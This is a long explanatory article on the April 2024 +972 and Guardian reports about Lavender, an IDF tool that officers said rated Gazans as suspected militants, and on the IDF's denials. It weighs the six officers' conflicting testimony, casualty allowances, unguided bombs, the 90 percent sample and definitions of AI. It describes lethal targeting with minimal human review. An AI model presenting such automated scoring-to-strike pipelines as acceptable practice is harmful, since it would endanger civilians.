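# The publication of the Lavender report in April 2024 and the Israeli military's denial

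## What did +972, Local Call and the Guardian publish on 3 April 2024?

Lavender is a software tool of Israel's military, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF). Intelligence officers who worked with it during the war in Gaza describe it as an artificial intelligence (AI) system that rates people by how likely they are to be militants, while the IDF describes it as a database. The tool became public on Wednesday 3 April 2024, when Abraham (2024) reported on it in *‘Lavender’*, for the magazine +972 and its Hebrew sister site Local Call. Abraham wrote that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the military had bombed many of them at home after very little human checking. McKernan and Davies (2024) reported the story in the British newspaper the Guardian on the same day, in *‘The machine did it coldly’*. Both articles are based on accounts from the same six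 unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. That evening, the IDF denied that it uses AI to identify terrorists.

### Background

The war began on 7 October 2023, when fighters led by Hamas, the Islamist group that governs Gaza, attacked southern Israel and killed about 1,200 people. Israel responded with a bombing campaign and later a ground invasion. By early April 2024, Gaza's health ministry had counted more than 32,000 dead, and the fighting had displaced nearly all of Gaza's 2.3 million people, according to Reuters' *US looking at report that Israel used AI to identify bombing targets* (2024). Almost half of those deaths came in the first six weeks, the period most of the officers' claims cover.

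+972 is a small non-profit outlet that Israeli and Palestinian journalists founded in 2010 with their own money. Its publisher has co-published Local Call since 2014. The outlet is open about its point of view, and its editors explain in +972 Magazine's *Our story* that they want Israel's occupation at the front of the coverage. Israel's military censor reads news about the army before it is published, as the Local Call editor Meron Rapoport told the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) for its *+972 and Local Call*. The censor's clearance is not evidence that a story is true.

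Yuval Abraham, who wrote the Lavender article, is an Israeli journalist based in Jerusalem. He told a festival panel in 2025 that he has two kinds of sources in the security forces. Some are whistleblowers who enlisted after 7 October and came to believe they were taking part in atrocities. Others see nothing wrong in what they did and talk freely about it. This second group is useful because they have little reason to discredit a policy they support. At least two of the six officers defended parts of the method.

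He had already written about another such tool for +972 Magazine in November 2023. *‘A mass assassination factory’* described the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), which recommends buildings and structures to strike. Seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community spoke to him for that article, and the IDF had announced the Gospel a few weeks earlier. The Gospel's recommendations included private homes where suspected militants lived, so its role partly overlapped with Lavender's. The article also explained how the military grades its civilian casualty allowance, the number of expected civilian deaths it permits in advance for a class of target. Under a directive of "Collateral Damage 5", officers could strike any target whose file predicted five civilian deaths or fewer.

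The reported conduct can be judged against international humanitarian law. *Main IHL rules governing hostilities* (2017), a summary by the International Committee of the Red Cross, starts with distinction, which requires an attacker to tell civilians from combatants and direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. The attacker must also do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military one. For a man marked by Lavender, it therefore matters how anyone checked that he was a militant and whether anyone weighed his importance against the lives of the people in the house with him.

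### Six officers, two newspapers

All six officers had served during the war and, according to Abraham, had first-hand involvement in using AI to generate targets for assassination. The same Wednesday, The Washington Times (2024) reported that the Guardian had received their accounts before +972 published its report. In the Fortune article *Israel’s reported use of AI in its Gaza war may explain thousands*, Meyer (2024) also wrote that +972 had shared the accounts with the Guardian.

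Some coverage soon overlooked the fact that the two reports shared their sources. By Sunday, Schrader (2024) had reported for the UPI news agency, in *Israel defends using AI database Lavender of alleged Hamas targets*, that the Guardian had "confirmed" the +972 report. A reader would take that to mean that the Guardian had found its own evidence. Both reports relied on testimony from the same six officers, so if the officers exaggerated or misunderstood what they saw, both are wrong in the same places. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* correctly described the Guardian's report as "based on the same sources". The Guardian's report does show that another newsroom found the accounts credible enough to print, which gives them some support, but much less than a seventh witness would.

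Abraham also gathered some evidence from sources other than the six officers. Residents of Gaza described particular strikes to him. He cites United Nations figures showing that 6,120 of the people killed in the first month of the war, more than half, belonged to 1,340 families. He also cites a lecture and a book by commanders in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. The residents' accounts and the figures support the claim that Israel bombed families in their homes on a large scale, but they cannot show that a Lavender rating led to any particular bombing. The article relies on the officers for that link.

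The stories came out two days after an Israeli airstrike killed seven workers of World Central Kitchen, the food charity of the chef José Andrés, as Axios' *Unforgivable* (2024) reported. Israel called the strike a tragic mistake. The officers' accounts do not concern the strike, but it had already put Israel's choice of targets under scrutiny abroad.

### What the officers described

In earlier wars, the officers said, the military reserved the label "human target" for senior commanders, whom it could bomb at home even if civilians were present. Adding one man to the list of targets required lengthy cross-checking. After 7 October the military extended the label to every member of Hamas's armed wing, whatever his rank, and the list grew from dozens of men to tens of thousands. A senior officer whom the article calls B. said that Israel did not know who the junior men were because it had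 not routinely tracked them before the war.

The military fed Lavender data on known members of Hamas and of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. The software learned which characteristics those people had in common, looked for them in the surveillance data that Israel holds on most of Gaza's population, and gave almost everyone a rating from 1 to 100. A person whose rating passed a set threshold became a potential target. The article credits this description to "sources" without saying how many. Some of the most widely repeated detail did not come from them. Meyer attributes to the officers a list of inputs that includes photos, phone data and social media contacts, but Abraham takes that list from the Unit 8200 commander's book, which never names Lavender.

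Four officers put the number of people marked at 37,000. B. called that a peak and said the number "changed all the time" because it depended on how broadly the military defined a Hamas operative. He also said that on days when targets ran short, his superiors pressed for more and the military lowered the rating threshold for attacks. The figure therefore counts the people marked at one threshold, not the people Israel attacked or killed.

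Lavender was at first an auxiliary tool. About two weeks into the war, the officers said, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and found that it had identified their affiliation with Hamas correctly in 90 percent of cases. The military then approved sweeping use of its lists. An error rate of 10 percent among 37,000 people would mean some 3,700 were marked wrongly, but there are reasons to think the true figure was higher. Lowering the threshold adds people who resemble known militants less closely, so the share of mistakes should rise, and a sample taken at one threshold does not show how accurate the system is at a lower one. One officer, who had worked with the data science team that trained Lavender, said that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. If the people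 who checked the sample used the term as loosely, they counted some civilians as correct identifications.

For junior suspects, human review was reduced to checking that the target was a man. The armed wings have no women in their ranks, so a woman on the list had to be an error. Several officers described this check, but the famous figure of 20 seconds per target comes only from B., who was describing his own practice. He said he did dozens of these checks a day and felt he had "zero added value as a human". The check could not catch a man who had been wrongly marked. B. said this was the most common kind of mistake, and that it happened when a militant had passed his phone to a son, an older brother or a stranger. He also said that permission to bomb still depended on an examination of the expected civilian harm, a point many retellings leave out.

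The next step was to find the man at home. Software called Where's Daddy? tracked marked people and alerted an officer when one of them entered the family house. One officer recalled adding about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the pace of strikes had dropped. The bomb could fall hours after the alert, and three officers said they had witnessed a strike on a private home when the intended target turned out not to be there.

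Three officers also said that the military used only unguided bombs on junior suspects, to save the expensive precise ones. A junior suspect who lived in a tower block was therefore fairly safe, because the military would not use a precise bomb to hit his floor, while one who lived in a low building could die with everybody else in it.

One officer said that in the first weeks of the war the military allowed up to 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior suspect, and another said up to 15. The numbers for senior commanders were far higher. B. said the military knew that its 2 December strike on Wisam Farhat, a Hamas battalion commander, would kill more than 100 civilians. Another officer said the military authorised about 300 civilian deaths to kill Ayman Nofal, a brigade commander, on 17 October.

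Software estimated how many people were in a house by taking the number of residents before the war and reducing it by the share of the neighbourhood thought to have fled. A house of ten in a half-empty district was counted as holding five. One officer said the model had no connection to reality and recalled a strike on a house where several families were hiding together. The officers said the military also skipped its usual assessment after strikes on junior suspects, so nobody learned how many civilians had died or whether the target had been killed.

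A fixed limit on civilian deaths does not necessarily violate the rule of proportionality if someone still assesses each strike within that limit. According to the officers, nobody did so for junior suspects. "In practice, the principle of proportionality did not exist," said A., who served in a target operations room. This is legally the most serious of the claims, and it concerns a decision by commanders and military lawyers. Its validity does not depend on whether software or clerks compiled the list.

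### Where the officers differ

The six officers' accounts conflict, most sharply over timing. E. said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two and stopped mainly to save munitions in case of a war with Hezbollah in Lebanon. Yet the officers date the approval of Lavender's lists to about two weeks into the war. If both are right, the mass strikes ended at about the time the military gave Lavender its sweeping role. Another officer contradicted E., saying that the tracking systems came to include everyone Lavender had marked, "tens of thousands" of people, only some weeks later, when Israeli brigades had entered Gaza. Abraham prints both versions and does not reconcile them. The officers do agree that by April 2024 the military had stopped generating junior targets in bulk.

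They also differ on how many civilian deaths were allowed per junior militant. A. remembered a limit of 20 for most of his service. B. remembered 15 in the first week, though in practice nobody really counted. He said the limit then dropped to five, which made attacks difficult because a whole family at home exceeded it, and later rose again. Both could be honest memories of different rooms in different weeks, but the discrepancy makes it unsafe to give one figure for the whole autumn.

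Not all six officers condemned the practices they described. B. said he had "much more trust in a statistical mechanism" than in a soldier who had lost a friend two days before. Another argued that in war there is no time to build a case against every junior militant, and that one has to accept the resulting margin of error and civilian deaths. A third was surprised at orders to bomb a house to kill a foot soldier, but thought such strikes more ethical than toppling empty high-rises for deterrence. All six said that Hamas puts military assets in and under civilian buildings. On the American programme Democracy Now! that week, Abraham spoke of soldiers "shocked by committing atrocities", which describes some of the six more accurately than others.

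The disagreements among the sources make a coached or coordinated story less likely. They also make some of the article's broader claims, such as that the military "almost completely relied on Lavender" in the first weeks, seem stronger than the testimony supports. The article attributes many claims only to "one source" or "another source", so readers often cannot tell whether the source is B. or someone new.

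### "Machine" and "database"

+972's headline called Lavender "the AI machine directing Israel's bombing spree in Gaza", and the article blamed thousands of deaths on the program's "decisions". The Guardian's headline said Israel had used AI to identify 37,000 Hamas targets. In retelling the Guardian's story, Schrader refers to an "AI database", and the Israeli outlet Ynetnews refers to a database of tens of thousands of marked individuals. The difference in wording mattered because the IDF also used the word "database" in its denial.

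Going by the officers' accounts, the verb in the Guardian's headline is more accurate than +972's "directing", which overstates Lavender's role. Lavender supplied names, but people decided that every junior militant was a target, set the rating threshold, fixed the allowance for civilian deaths and picked the bombs. +972 was more careful in another respect, because it wrote of *suspected* militants. The Guardian's headline called them "Hamas targets", although the officers said one in ten were not militants. The Guardian's quotation about the machine doing it "coldly" reads like an accusation, but in the +972 article B. says this to explain why he trusted the machine.

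### The first week

Other newsrooms mostly repeated the claims with attribution. Meyer wrote on 4 April that Fortune could not verify the officers' accounts, under a headline suggesting that the reported use of AI might explain thousands of civilian deaths. John's CNN article, *Israel is using artificial intelligence to help pick bombing targets in Gaza*, kept "report says" in its headline and attributed the claims to +972 throughout. The Washington Times led with the Israeli denial and observed that Abraham was "not a dispassionate observer", since he had disclosed in November that an Israeli strike hit the home of a close friend. Ynetnews misquoted the Guardian as reporting 15 or 20 permitted civilian deaths for every five targets, when the Guardian had given those numbers for airstrikes on low-ranking militants and did not mention five. None of these reports cited any witnesses beyond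 the original six.

White House national security spokesman John Kirby told CNN on 4 April that the United States was looking into the report and had not verified it, according to Reuters. President Biden warned Prime Minister Netanyahu the same day that American support for the offensive could depend on steps to protect aid workers and civilians. The White House account of the call, as reported by Reuters, does not mention Lavender. On 5 April, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said he was "deeply troubled" by reports that Israel's bombing campaign used AI to identify targets in crowded residential areas, according to UN News' *News in Brief 5 April 2024* (2024).

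## What did the Israeli military say in reply?

The IDF has answered the officers' claims in several texts since April 2024. In each, it mainly argues that software helps analysts sort intelligence the military already holds, and that people decide who is a target. The texts differ in how much the IDF denies and how precisely.

### The statement to +972

The earliest reply came from the IDF Spokesperson, the military's press office, and Abraham quotes it in parts throughout his article. The Spokesperson denied that the military used AI to incriminate targets. "Incrimination" is the military's word for building the case that a person is a legitimate target. It said the tools are "auxiliary tools that assist officers in the process of incrimination", and that an analyst must still examine each target independently and verify that it is lawful. It also denied that a kill list of 37,000 people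 existed.

According to the officers, Lavender stopped being just an auxiliary tool once the military approved sweeping use of its lists. The dispute is therefore more about whether Lavender's role changed in October 2023 than about what the military built it for.

On civilian deaths, the Spokesperson said that Hamas uses the population as human shields and fights from hospitals, mosques, schools and UN facilities. If so, even lawful attacks on Hamas will kill civilians, and a high death toll does not prove that the military chose its targets unlawfully. The Spokesperson also said that the military examines each target individually and does not attack when it expects excessive harm to civilians.

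### The full statement

The IDF posted a much longer reply on its website on the evening of 3 April, under the heading "IDF Response as Sent to the Guardian". Meyer wrote that the military issued it to the Guardian after the story was published. The reply refers to "your questions", so the Guardian had sent the IDF questions at some point. The newspaper may have asked before publication and received a late answer, or asked again afterwards. The questions do not seem to be public, so it is hard to tell whether the IDF avoided a claim or was never asked about it.

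The copy on the IDF's website also lacks a sentence from the reply in which the IDF called some of the claims "baseless in fact" and said that others showed a flawed understanding of its directives and of international law. It did not say which claims were which. Michael Schmitt, a scholar of the law of war at the US military academy at West Point, quotes the sentence in the Lieber Institute's *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024).

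In its central denial, the IDF wrote that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives", nor one that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. It said that it does use information management tools, which help analysts gather and study intelligence from many sources. It also said that its directives require analysts to check for themselves that each target meets the definitions in international law and the IDF's own further restrictions.

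The IDF did not name Lavender. It put "system" in quotation marks and wrote that the Guardian was asking about "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources". It said the database provides up-to-date information on the military operatives of terrorist organisations and is "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack".

Schmitt's Lieber Institute article gives an example of how such a database could work. Suppose the military intercepts a call about a coming rocket attack from the phone of a suspected Hamas member. An analyst who must decide whether the man is a member queries Lavender and receives everything the military has collected on him. Lavender makes the search faster and the analyst less likely to miss something, including a record that might clear the man, but the analyst still makes the decision. Schmitt also finds the apparent size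 of the database unsurprising, because Hamas's armed wing had 30,000 to 40,000 members when the war began. He had no first-hand knowledge of how the IDF uses Lavender, so his example shows only that the IDF's account is plausible.

The IDF also wrote that international law makes any member of an organised armed group a lawful target, along with anyone who takes a direct part in hostilities, and that its legal policy on this "did not change during the course of the war". On this view, a junior fighter is as lawful a target as a commander, so pursuing junior fighters needed no new legal rule. At least one of the officers accepted the principle. A., who said that proportionality did not exist in practice, also told Abraham that killing any Hamas soldier was "clearly permitted and legitimate in terms of international law". A. objected to the number of civilians the military would let die with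 the target.

The IDF replied to that objection by describing its procedures. It said they require an individual assessment of the expected military advantage and civilian harm for each target, and that commanders do not make these assessments "categorically". It said the assessments draw on a variety of methods and intelligence sources. The IDF also argued that a strike must be judged on the information its commander had beforehand, not on its results. This is legally sound, since proportionality concerns expected harm, and even many civilian deaths do not by themselves prove a violation. But the officers' most serious claim, that the military had fixed the acceptable number of deaths in advance, was also about expected harm.

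Three officers had said that the military used only unguided bombs on junior suspects. The IDF replied that such bombs are standard weapons in developed militaries. They cannot steer after release, but the IDF said that trained pilots can drop them with a high level of precision because the aircraft's systems calculate the release point. It said it chooses the munition for each target after considering the building, its surroundings and the possible effects on nearby civilians. It added that the "clear majority" of the munitions used in strikes were precision-guided, but gave no figure. Abraham cites a US intelligence estimate, which CNN reported in December 2023, that about 45 percent of the munitions Israel's air force had used in Gaza were unguided. By that estimate a narrow majority were guided, though the share could have changed by April.

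The IDF wrote that it "outright rejects" the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their houses. This denies a policy of killing on that scale, but not that the military bombed suspects at home. The IDF also wrote that it examines and investigates "exceptional incidents", but did not say whether these included any of the strikes the officers described.

### The spokesmen on X

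Lieutenant Colonel Peter Lerner, an IDF spokesman, went further in posts on X the same evening, accusing the reporters of "poor media ethics". "NO Hamas individual was targeted with an expected 100 civilian casualties," he wrote, according to The Washington Times, which misprinted his name as Werner. He also wrote that no Hamas individual "was automatically approved for attack with an expected 15-20 casualties".

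Lerner's first denial is broader than his second. The second includes the word "automatically", so it would be true even if the military had approved such strikes one at a time. The first has no such qualification and directly contradicts B.'s account of the strike on Wisam Farhat.

The military later qualified the first denial. Responding in January 2025 to a New York Times article about its conduct in the first weeks of the war, the IDF (2025) wrote that it had never authorised an attack that "only sought to eliminate a single Hamas commander" when it expected to endanger more than 100 people. It acknowledged that it had attacked senior figures who were operating with lower-ranking militants from important military sites, despite the possibility of multiple casualties, because the expected military advantage was large. This wording does not rule out a strike that put more than 100 people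 at risk, as long as the commander was not the only target. Lerner had not mentioned such an exception, though he may have had one in mind.

The same response contains the military's best explanation of the casualty numbers. The IDF says its regulations can set thresholds of expected civilian harm above which a more senior commander must approve a strike. A figure of 20 would then determine who had to approve the strike, and an officer approving one below that threshold would still have to decide whether the expected harm was excessive. The IDF says it adjusted these levels of authority during the war but never relieved commanders of the duty to make that decision. This could explain why officers remember fixed numbers while the military denies having a fixed allowance, but it does not establish whether anyone assessed the strikes individually.

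On 7 April another spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, replied to the Guardian on social media. Schrader's report for UPI (2024) quotes him as calling Lavender a "mere database" that cross-checks existing information, similar to those other militaries use. He said it was "designed to aid human analysis, not to replace it". Shoshani also said that the decision to attack was a separate process from the analyst's work, and that both an intelligence officer and a field commander had to approve every target.

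UPI found it unclear how he was distinguishing a database of operatives from a list of targets. Israel claims the right to attack any member of Hamas, so a database of supposed members would in effect be a list of potential targets. In the IDF's account, an entry gives an analyst a reason to look at a man, and he becomes a target only if the analyst establishes that he is a member. The distinction is real, but it protects civilians only if analysts do that work.

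### The explainer of June 2024

The IDF (2024) published its fullest account of the tools, an explainer, on 18 June, more than two months after the story. The page now lists 19 October 2026 as its last update but does not indicate what changed. In the current text, the IDF calls two media claims "completely false": that the Gospel and Lavender use AI to select targets autonomously, and that the military uses them to strike in violation of international law.

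The IDF says it uses the tools because it has so much intelligence to process. Hamas has tens of thousands of militants and hides its men and equipment among civilians, so deciding whether one person or building is a valid target may require satellite images, intercepted communications, informants' reports and captured documents. Software can bring these together faster than people can. The IDF argues that an analyst who sees more of the relevant material makes fewer mistakes, which would mean the tools help protect civilians.

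The IDF describes the Gospel, which it first used in an operation in Gaza in 2021, as a tool that combines data from separate datasets and suggests physical objects for an analyst to investigate. It says the analyst must then examine the basis for the suggestion. It describes Lavender as a "general-purpose database" that organises and connects existing information about operatives in Gaza, and does not describe it as suggesting anyone. The IDF says it regularly updates the database and verifies its data, and that nobody may identify a man as a target solely because he is in it. That still allows his inclusion to count as part of the evidence.

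An unpublished standing procedure of the Intelligence Directorate governs what happens next. An analyst identifies the target, and an authorised intelligence officer has to approve it. Officers from other professions then give their assessments, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. The procedures also require feasible precautions and a proportionality assessment before the attack. If everyone follows them, both the analyst and the intelligence officer have the chance to catch a wrong entry in Lavender before a commander considers a strike.

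Nothing in the earlier text shows that the IDF has changed its account of Lavender since June 2024. Ten days after the explainer appeared, Schmitt's Lieber Institute article described Lavender in much the same way, as a database that does not independently identify anyone as a lawful target. In January 2025 the IDF repeated that its technologies merely help analysts cross-reference existing sources.

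In its full statement of April 2024, the IDF denied having any AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts who is one. In its current explainer, the IDF does not repeat that sentence, but denies that its tools select targets autonomously or replace the analyst. This denial is narrower, because software could rate people for an analyst to review without doing either. The April statement is still on the IDF's website, so the military has not withdrawn the broader denial.

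The military's language about the Gospel has changed more clearly. In November 2023, in a passage that The Washington Times quotes in translation, the IDF described it as a system that used automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace" and made recommendations with the help of AI. In the current explainer, the IDF calls it a "technical tool" and says it cannot generate targets on its own. The human role the IDF describes has changed less than its wording. In the 2023 text, too, a person identified the target, and the aim was for that identification to match the machine's recommendation completely.

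By January 2025 the military had also responded to a claim by officers, reported by The New York Times, that some units had treated men as confirmed militants simply because Lavender listed them. The IDF said that this would breach its protocols and that it knew of no such cases. It suggested that the officers might not have known about later checks by commanders, and said it could not examine their knowledge or credibility because they were unnamed.

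## Which of the claims did the reply answer?

The military answered some of the officers' claims directly and did not address others. The table compares the main claims, as Abraham reported them, with what the IDF wrote and its spokesmen posted in April 2024. "Denied outright" means the IDF rejected the claim itself. "Answered with a rule" means the IDF responded to the officers' account of what people did by describing what its procedures require.

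| What the officers said | What the IDF replied | Kind of reply |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system rates people in Gaza by how likely they are to be militants | It uses no AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts who is one | Denied outright |
| Up to 15 or 20 civilians could die with any junior suspect, and nobody weighed the individual case | Nobody approved such attacks automatically, and each strike gets its own assessment | Denied outright |
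| The military accepted more than 100 civilian deaths to kill one commander | It targeted no Hamas individual with 100 expected civilian casualties | Denied outright |
| Staff adopted Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind them | Directives require analysts to examine every target independently | Answered with a rule |
| Software estimated how many people were in a house, and nobody checked | The IDF uses various methods to make the most accurate assessment possible | Answered with a rule |
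| Lavender marked up to 37,000 suspects for attack | No such kill list exists, and the database is not a list of confirmed operatives | Answered with a different claim |
| The military used only unguided bombs on junior suspects | The clear majority of all munitions used in strikes were guided | Answered with a different claim |
| The military bombed suspects at home as a first option | It had no policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes | Answered with a different claim |
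| After 7 October every member of the armed wing became a "human target" | The legal rule on who is a lawful target did not change | Answered with a different claim |
| A sample found Lavender right in 90 percent of cases | None | Not answered |
| For junior suspects, staff checked only that the target was a man | None, apart from the general directive | Not answered |
| Where's Daddy? alerted officers when a marked person came home | None | Not answered |

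### Database or AI system?

The IDF did not deny that Lavender exists, as Nover noted in *Israel's lethal AI*. It disputed what Lavender is.

Suppose the military holds a file on an electrician in Khan Younis. An informant once reported that he repaired a generator for a Hamas unit, and his phone has called a squad commander's phone four times. An analyst types in the electrician's number, and the software returns both items, his address, and a note that the squad commander is his brother-in-law. This cross-referencing returns only reports about this man, and the analyst can read them and conclude that he is just a tradesman related to a squad commander.

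Scoring starts from the files of known militants and the characteristics they share. Abraham's examples from the Unit 8200 commander's book include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. The electrician has had three phones in a year, has moved twice, and belongs to a family WhatsApp group that includes his brother-in-law. The software gives him 78 out of 100. This score measures how closely his file resembles the files of people thought to be members of Hamas, though nobody has reported that he is one.

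Human Rights Watch (2024) believes that Lavender, or a tool built on the same technology, uses a method called positive-unlabelled learning. The "positives" are the people the military already suspects, and everyone else is unlabelled, so the software has no list of confirmed civilians to learn from. A high score for an unlabelled man may therefore be a discovery or a mistake, and somebody has to look at his case because the training data cannot be used to tell which.

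A database can hold the result of all this, with the electrician's phone number in one field and his score of 78 in another. An officer can then select everyone whose score is above a threshold. At a threshold of 80 the electrician is an ordinary resident, but if the officer lowers it to 75 because targets have run short, he becomes a potential target, although nothing about him has changed. "Simply a database" is therefore compatible with the officers' description, though incomplete. The Guardian, which printed the full statement, also treated the terms as compatible. Its *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024) introduces Lavender as an "AI-powered database".

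The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that includes Israel, provides an outside test with its definition of "AI system", a term it chose because it found "AI" alone too hard to define. Under its November 2023 definition, which CR-online's *OECD updates definition of Artificial Intelligence* reproduces, an AI system infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or recommendations. Software that learns from known militants and then gives the electrician a score of 78 plainly qualifies, wherever the military stores the score, though software that only looks up his score would not normally qualify.

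The IDF did more than call Lavender a database. In its full statement, it also denied using any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". A rating of how likely someone is to be a militant is such a prediction, because in statistics the word covers any estimate of an unknown fact, including a present one. Schmitt uses it more narrowly in his Lieber Institute article, where he writes that Lavender has no predictive function and does not anticipate who might *become* a member. On that usage, software could still estimate who is already a member. But the IDF's sentence is about whether a person *is* a terrorist, so Schmitt's narrower meaning does not fit it. The denial would conflict with the officers' account even if another program calculated the ratings and Lavender only stored them, since the IDF denied using any such system. The officers and the IDF cannot both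 be right on this point, unless the IDF means something much narrower by "artificial intelligence" than the OECD does.

### What the directives require and what officers did

The IDF answered the claim about human review by citing its directives, which require an independent examination of each target. B. had said that he spent 20 seconds on a junior suspect and checked only the suspect's sex, and the directives don't show whether he followed them. Christopher Elliott, a war crimes researcher, made this point three weeks after the story in *Expedient or Reckless?*, a post on the legal blog Opinio Juris, and noted that the IDF "does not explicitly deny" the 20-second review.

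B. was also describing more than his own corner-cutting. According to the officers, the military itself approved the sweeping use of Lavender's lists after the sample check, and staff were to treat a marking much like an order. If so, restating the standing rule doesn't answer the claim that the military had relaxed it. In its full statement, the IDF did not deny that it gave such an approval.

Schmitt makes a better argument for the military in his Lieber Institute article. He says critics have taken the 20 seconds out of context, because professional armed forces verify a target in several steps and the review of Lavender's output is only one of them. Some targets, such as a rocket launcher, also take very little time to verify. This fits Shoshani's statement, reported by UPI, that an intelligence officer and a field commander must both approve every target. But the later steps help a wrongly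 marked man only if someone checks again whether he is a militant. In B.'s account, the next step after the 20-second check was to assess the expected civilian harm, which concerns the man's household and assumes that he is a militant. Schmitt himself calls reports that analysts accepted the output without further assessment "especially troubling".

The IDF's statement that Lavender is not a list of confirmed operatives has a similar weakness, because it is consistent with the officers' complaint. The officers never said that anyone had confirmed the people on the list, only that staff treated Lavender's marking of a junior suspect as good enough.

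### The casualty allowance

The IDF's denials of a fixed casualty allowance do answer the officers' claim, because the officers were describing a policy. A. said that anyone who had worn a Hamas uniform in the past year or two "could be bombed with 20", even without special permission. Lerner replied, in the posts that The Washington Times quoted, that the military had not automatically approved anyone for attack on such numbers. The IDF wrote that it does not make its assessments categorically, and in January 2025 it added that its regulations do not generally authorise an acceptable number of civilians to endanger.

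The military's later explanation, that such numbers determine who must approve a strike, would narrow the gap between the accounts, and it has parallels in American practice. General Peter Gersten, a deputy commander in the American campaign against the Islamic State, said in 2021 that a strike expected to kill 15 civilians departed from procedure and needed permission from the head of US Central Command, according to Abraham. For a strike on a low-level commander, the number was typically zero. Brian Cox, a former American military lawyer, wrote in comments under Elliott's article that the purpose of formal casualty estimates is to identify the right officer to approve an attack, and that somebody must still assess the expected harm.

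An officer working below such a threshold would need no special permission, as A. remembered. But this doesn't settle whether anyone assessed each strike. It also doesn't explain why the threshold for a foot soldier was 20, which is far more permissive than the threshold of zero for a low-level commander.

### Bombs, homes and the policy that "did not change"

The officers' claim about unguided bombs covered only strikes on junior suspects, but the IDF's reply covered all the munitions it used in strikes, including those aimed at tunnels, launchers and commanders. *Nearly half of the Israeli munitions dropped on Gaza are imprecise*, the December 2023 CNN report by Bertrand and Lillis that gave the 45 percent estimate, put the unguided share at 40 to 45 percent of 29,000 air-to-ground munitions, or 11,600 to 13,050 bombs. If that estimate is right, the IDF could have used unguided bombs in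 every strike on a junior suspect and still have used guided weapons most of the time.

The IDF also argued that trained pilots can drop unguided bombs precisely, and this has some outside support. A US official told Bertrand and Lillis that Israeli pilots released such bombs in a steep dive, which the Americans believed made them about as precise as guided ones. Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeting chief, was less convinced and said that accuracy could vary greatly from one moment to the next. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, distinguishes precision, the likelihood of hitting the intended target, from discrimination, which means hitting nothing else. This limits how much the dispute matters for the families, because the officers complained that the bomb brought the house down on everyone inside, and even a perfectly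 aimed bomb does that.

The figure of 37,000 helps explain why the IDF rejected any policy "to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes". A reader could take the article to mean that the military set out to kill all 37,000 at home, and the IDF was entitled to deny that. But the officers described less than that. B. spoke of having killed "thousands", and E. said the mass strikes lasted only a week or two.

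The IDF wrote in its full statement that its legal practice and policy "did not change during the course of the war". In context, this refers only to the legal rule on who is a lawful target, though on its own it could be read as a denial that the military loosened its rules after 7 October. The officers described changes in whom the military would bomb at home and how many civilians could die with him, but they did not say the legal rule had changed, and it could stay the same while both of those changed. The IDF's sentence does not mention the casualty allowance.

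### The claims without an answer

In its statement to +972, the IDF denied that a kill list of 37,000 people existed. But it has not said in any published reply how many people are in the database or whether Lavender ever marked 37,000 people as suspects. It also did not mention Where's Daddy?, the 90 percent sample, or the check that the target was a man. The version of its explainer updated in October 2026 still does not mention them.

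The sample matters most because it is the only reported measurement of Lavender's accuracy. How reliable is the resulting estimate of 3,700 wrong markings, or 10 percent of 37,000?

Chance alone makes the 10 percent error rate imprecise. Abraham gives the sample size only as several hundred. If it was 300, the usual 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 7 to 13 percent, or roughly 2,500 to 5,000 people on a list of 37,000.

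The rating threshold is a bigger problem, since nobody has said that the sample and the peak list used the same one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the military drew the sample from a list of 20,000 people, of whom 2,000 were not militants. It then lowered the threshold and added 17,000 weaker matches, of whom 30 percent were not militants. The new list would contain 7,100 errors, or 19 percent, even if the check had correctly found 10 percent on the old one. The true rate could also have been below 10 percent if the military improved the software after the check, although RUSI found no indication that the military had a process for correcting the model in use.

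Above all, the figure of 3,700 would count people wrongly marked, not people killed. The military did not attack everyone it marked. C., one of the officers, said that whenever a strike fell through there were "another 36,000 waiting". The figure also leaves out the relatives and neighbours who died in strikes on marked men, whether or not the men were correctly marked. Multiplying the 37,000 people on the list by the casualty allowance of 20 gives an even worse estimate of deaths, 740,000, which is almost a third of Gaza's population. The allowance is the maximum for a single strike, so it cannot be used to estimate the deaths across all of them.

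### Reasons for saying little

The IDF did not admit a claim by leaving it unanswered, and it had respectable reasons to be brief. If it explained how its software tracks a man to his house, or which habits raise his rating, Hamas could tell its members how to avoid being tracked or rated highly. The Guardian's unseen questions may explain some of the omissions. The IDF also did not know the names, ranks or postings of the witnesses it was answering. RUSI, though highly critical of the bombing, concedes that outsiders cannot fully judge the reported claims without access to the IDF's systems.

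Cox pressed the point about witnesses hardest. He called the case against the IDF hearsay from people whose credibility no outside reader can test, and asked Elliott to imagine convicting someone of a crime on such evidence. Elliott, a former journalist, answered that sources with such information have good reason to stay anonymous, that he trusted the two outlets' methods, and that many of the outlets' factual claims agreed with the IDF's own. Cox is right about the standard for a conviction, but a press office faces a lower one and can deny a claim without knowing who made it, as Lerner did that same evening.

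Secrecy is a good reason for the military not to discuss Where's Daddy?, but it doesn't explain as well why the military didn't say that analysts did more than listen for a male voice. Saying so would have told Hamas nothing useful. The unseen questions are a weaker excuse for omissions in the military's later replies, because every claim was public from 3 April.

Elliott thinks the two accounts can largely be reconciled. In his view, the IDF correctly describes what the military designed the tools to do and how targeting is supposed to work, while the officers describe how, in the shock after 7 October, people came to approve targets using software meant to give an analyst a starting point.

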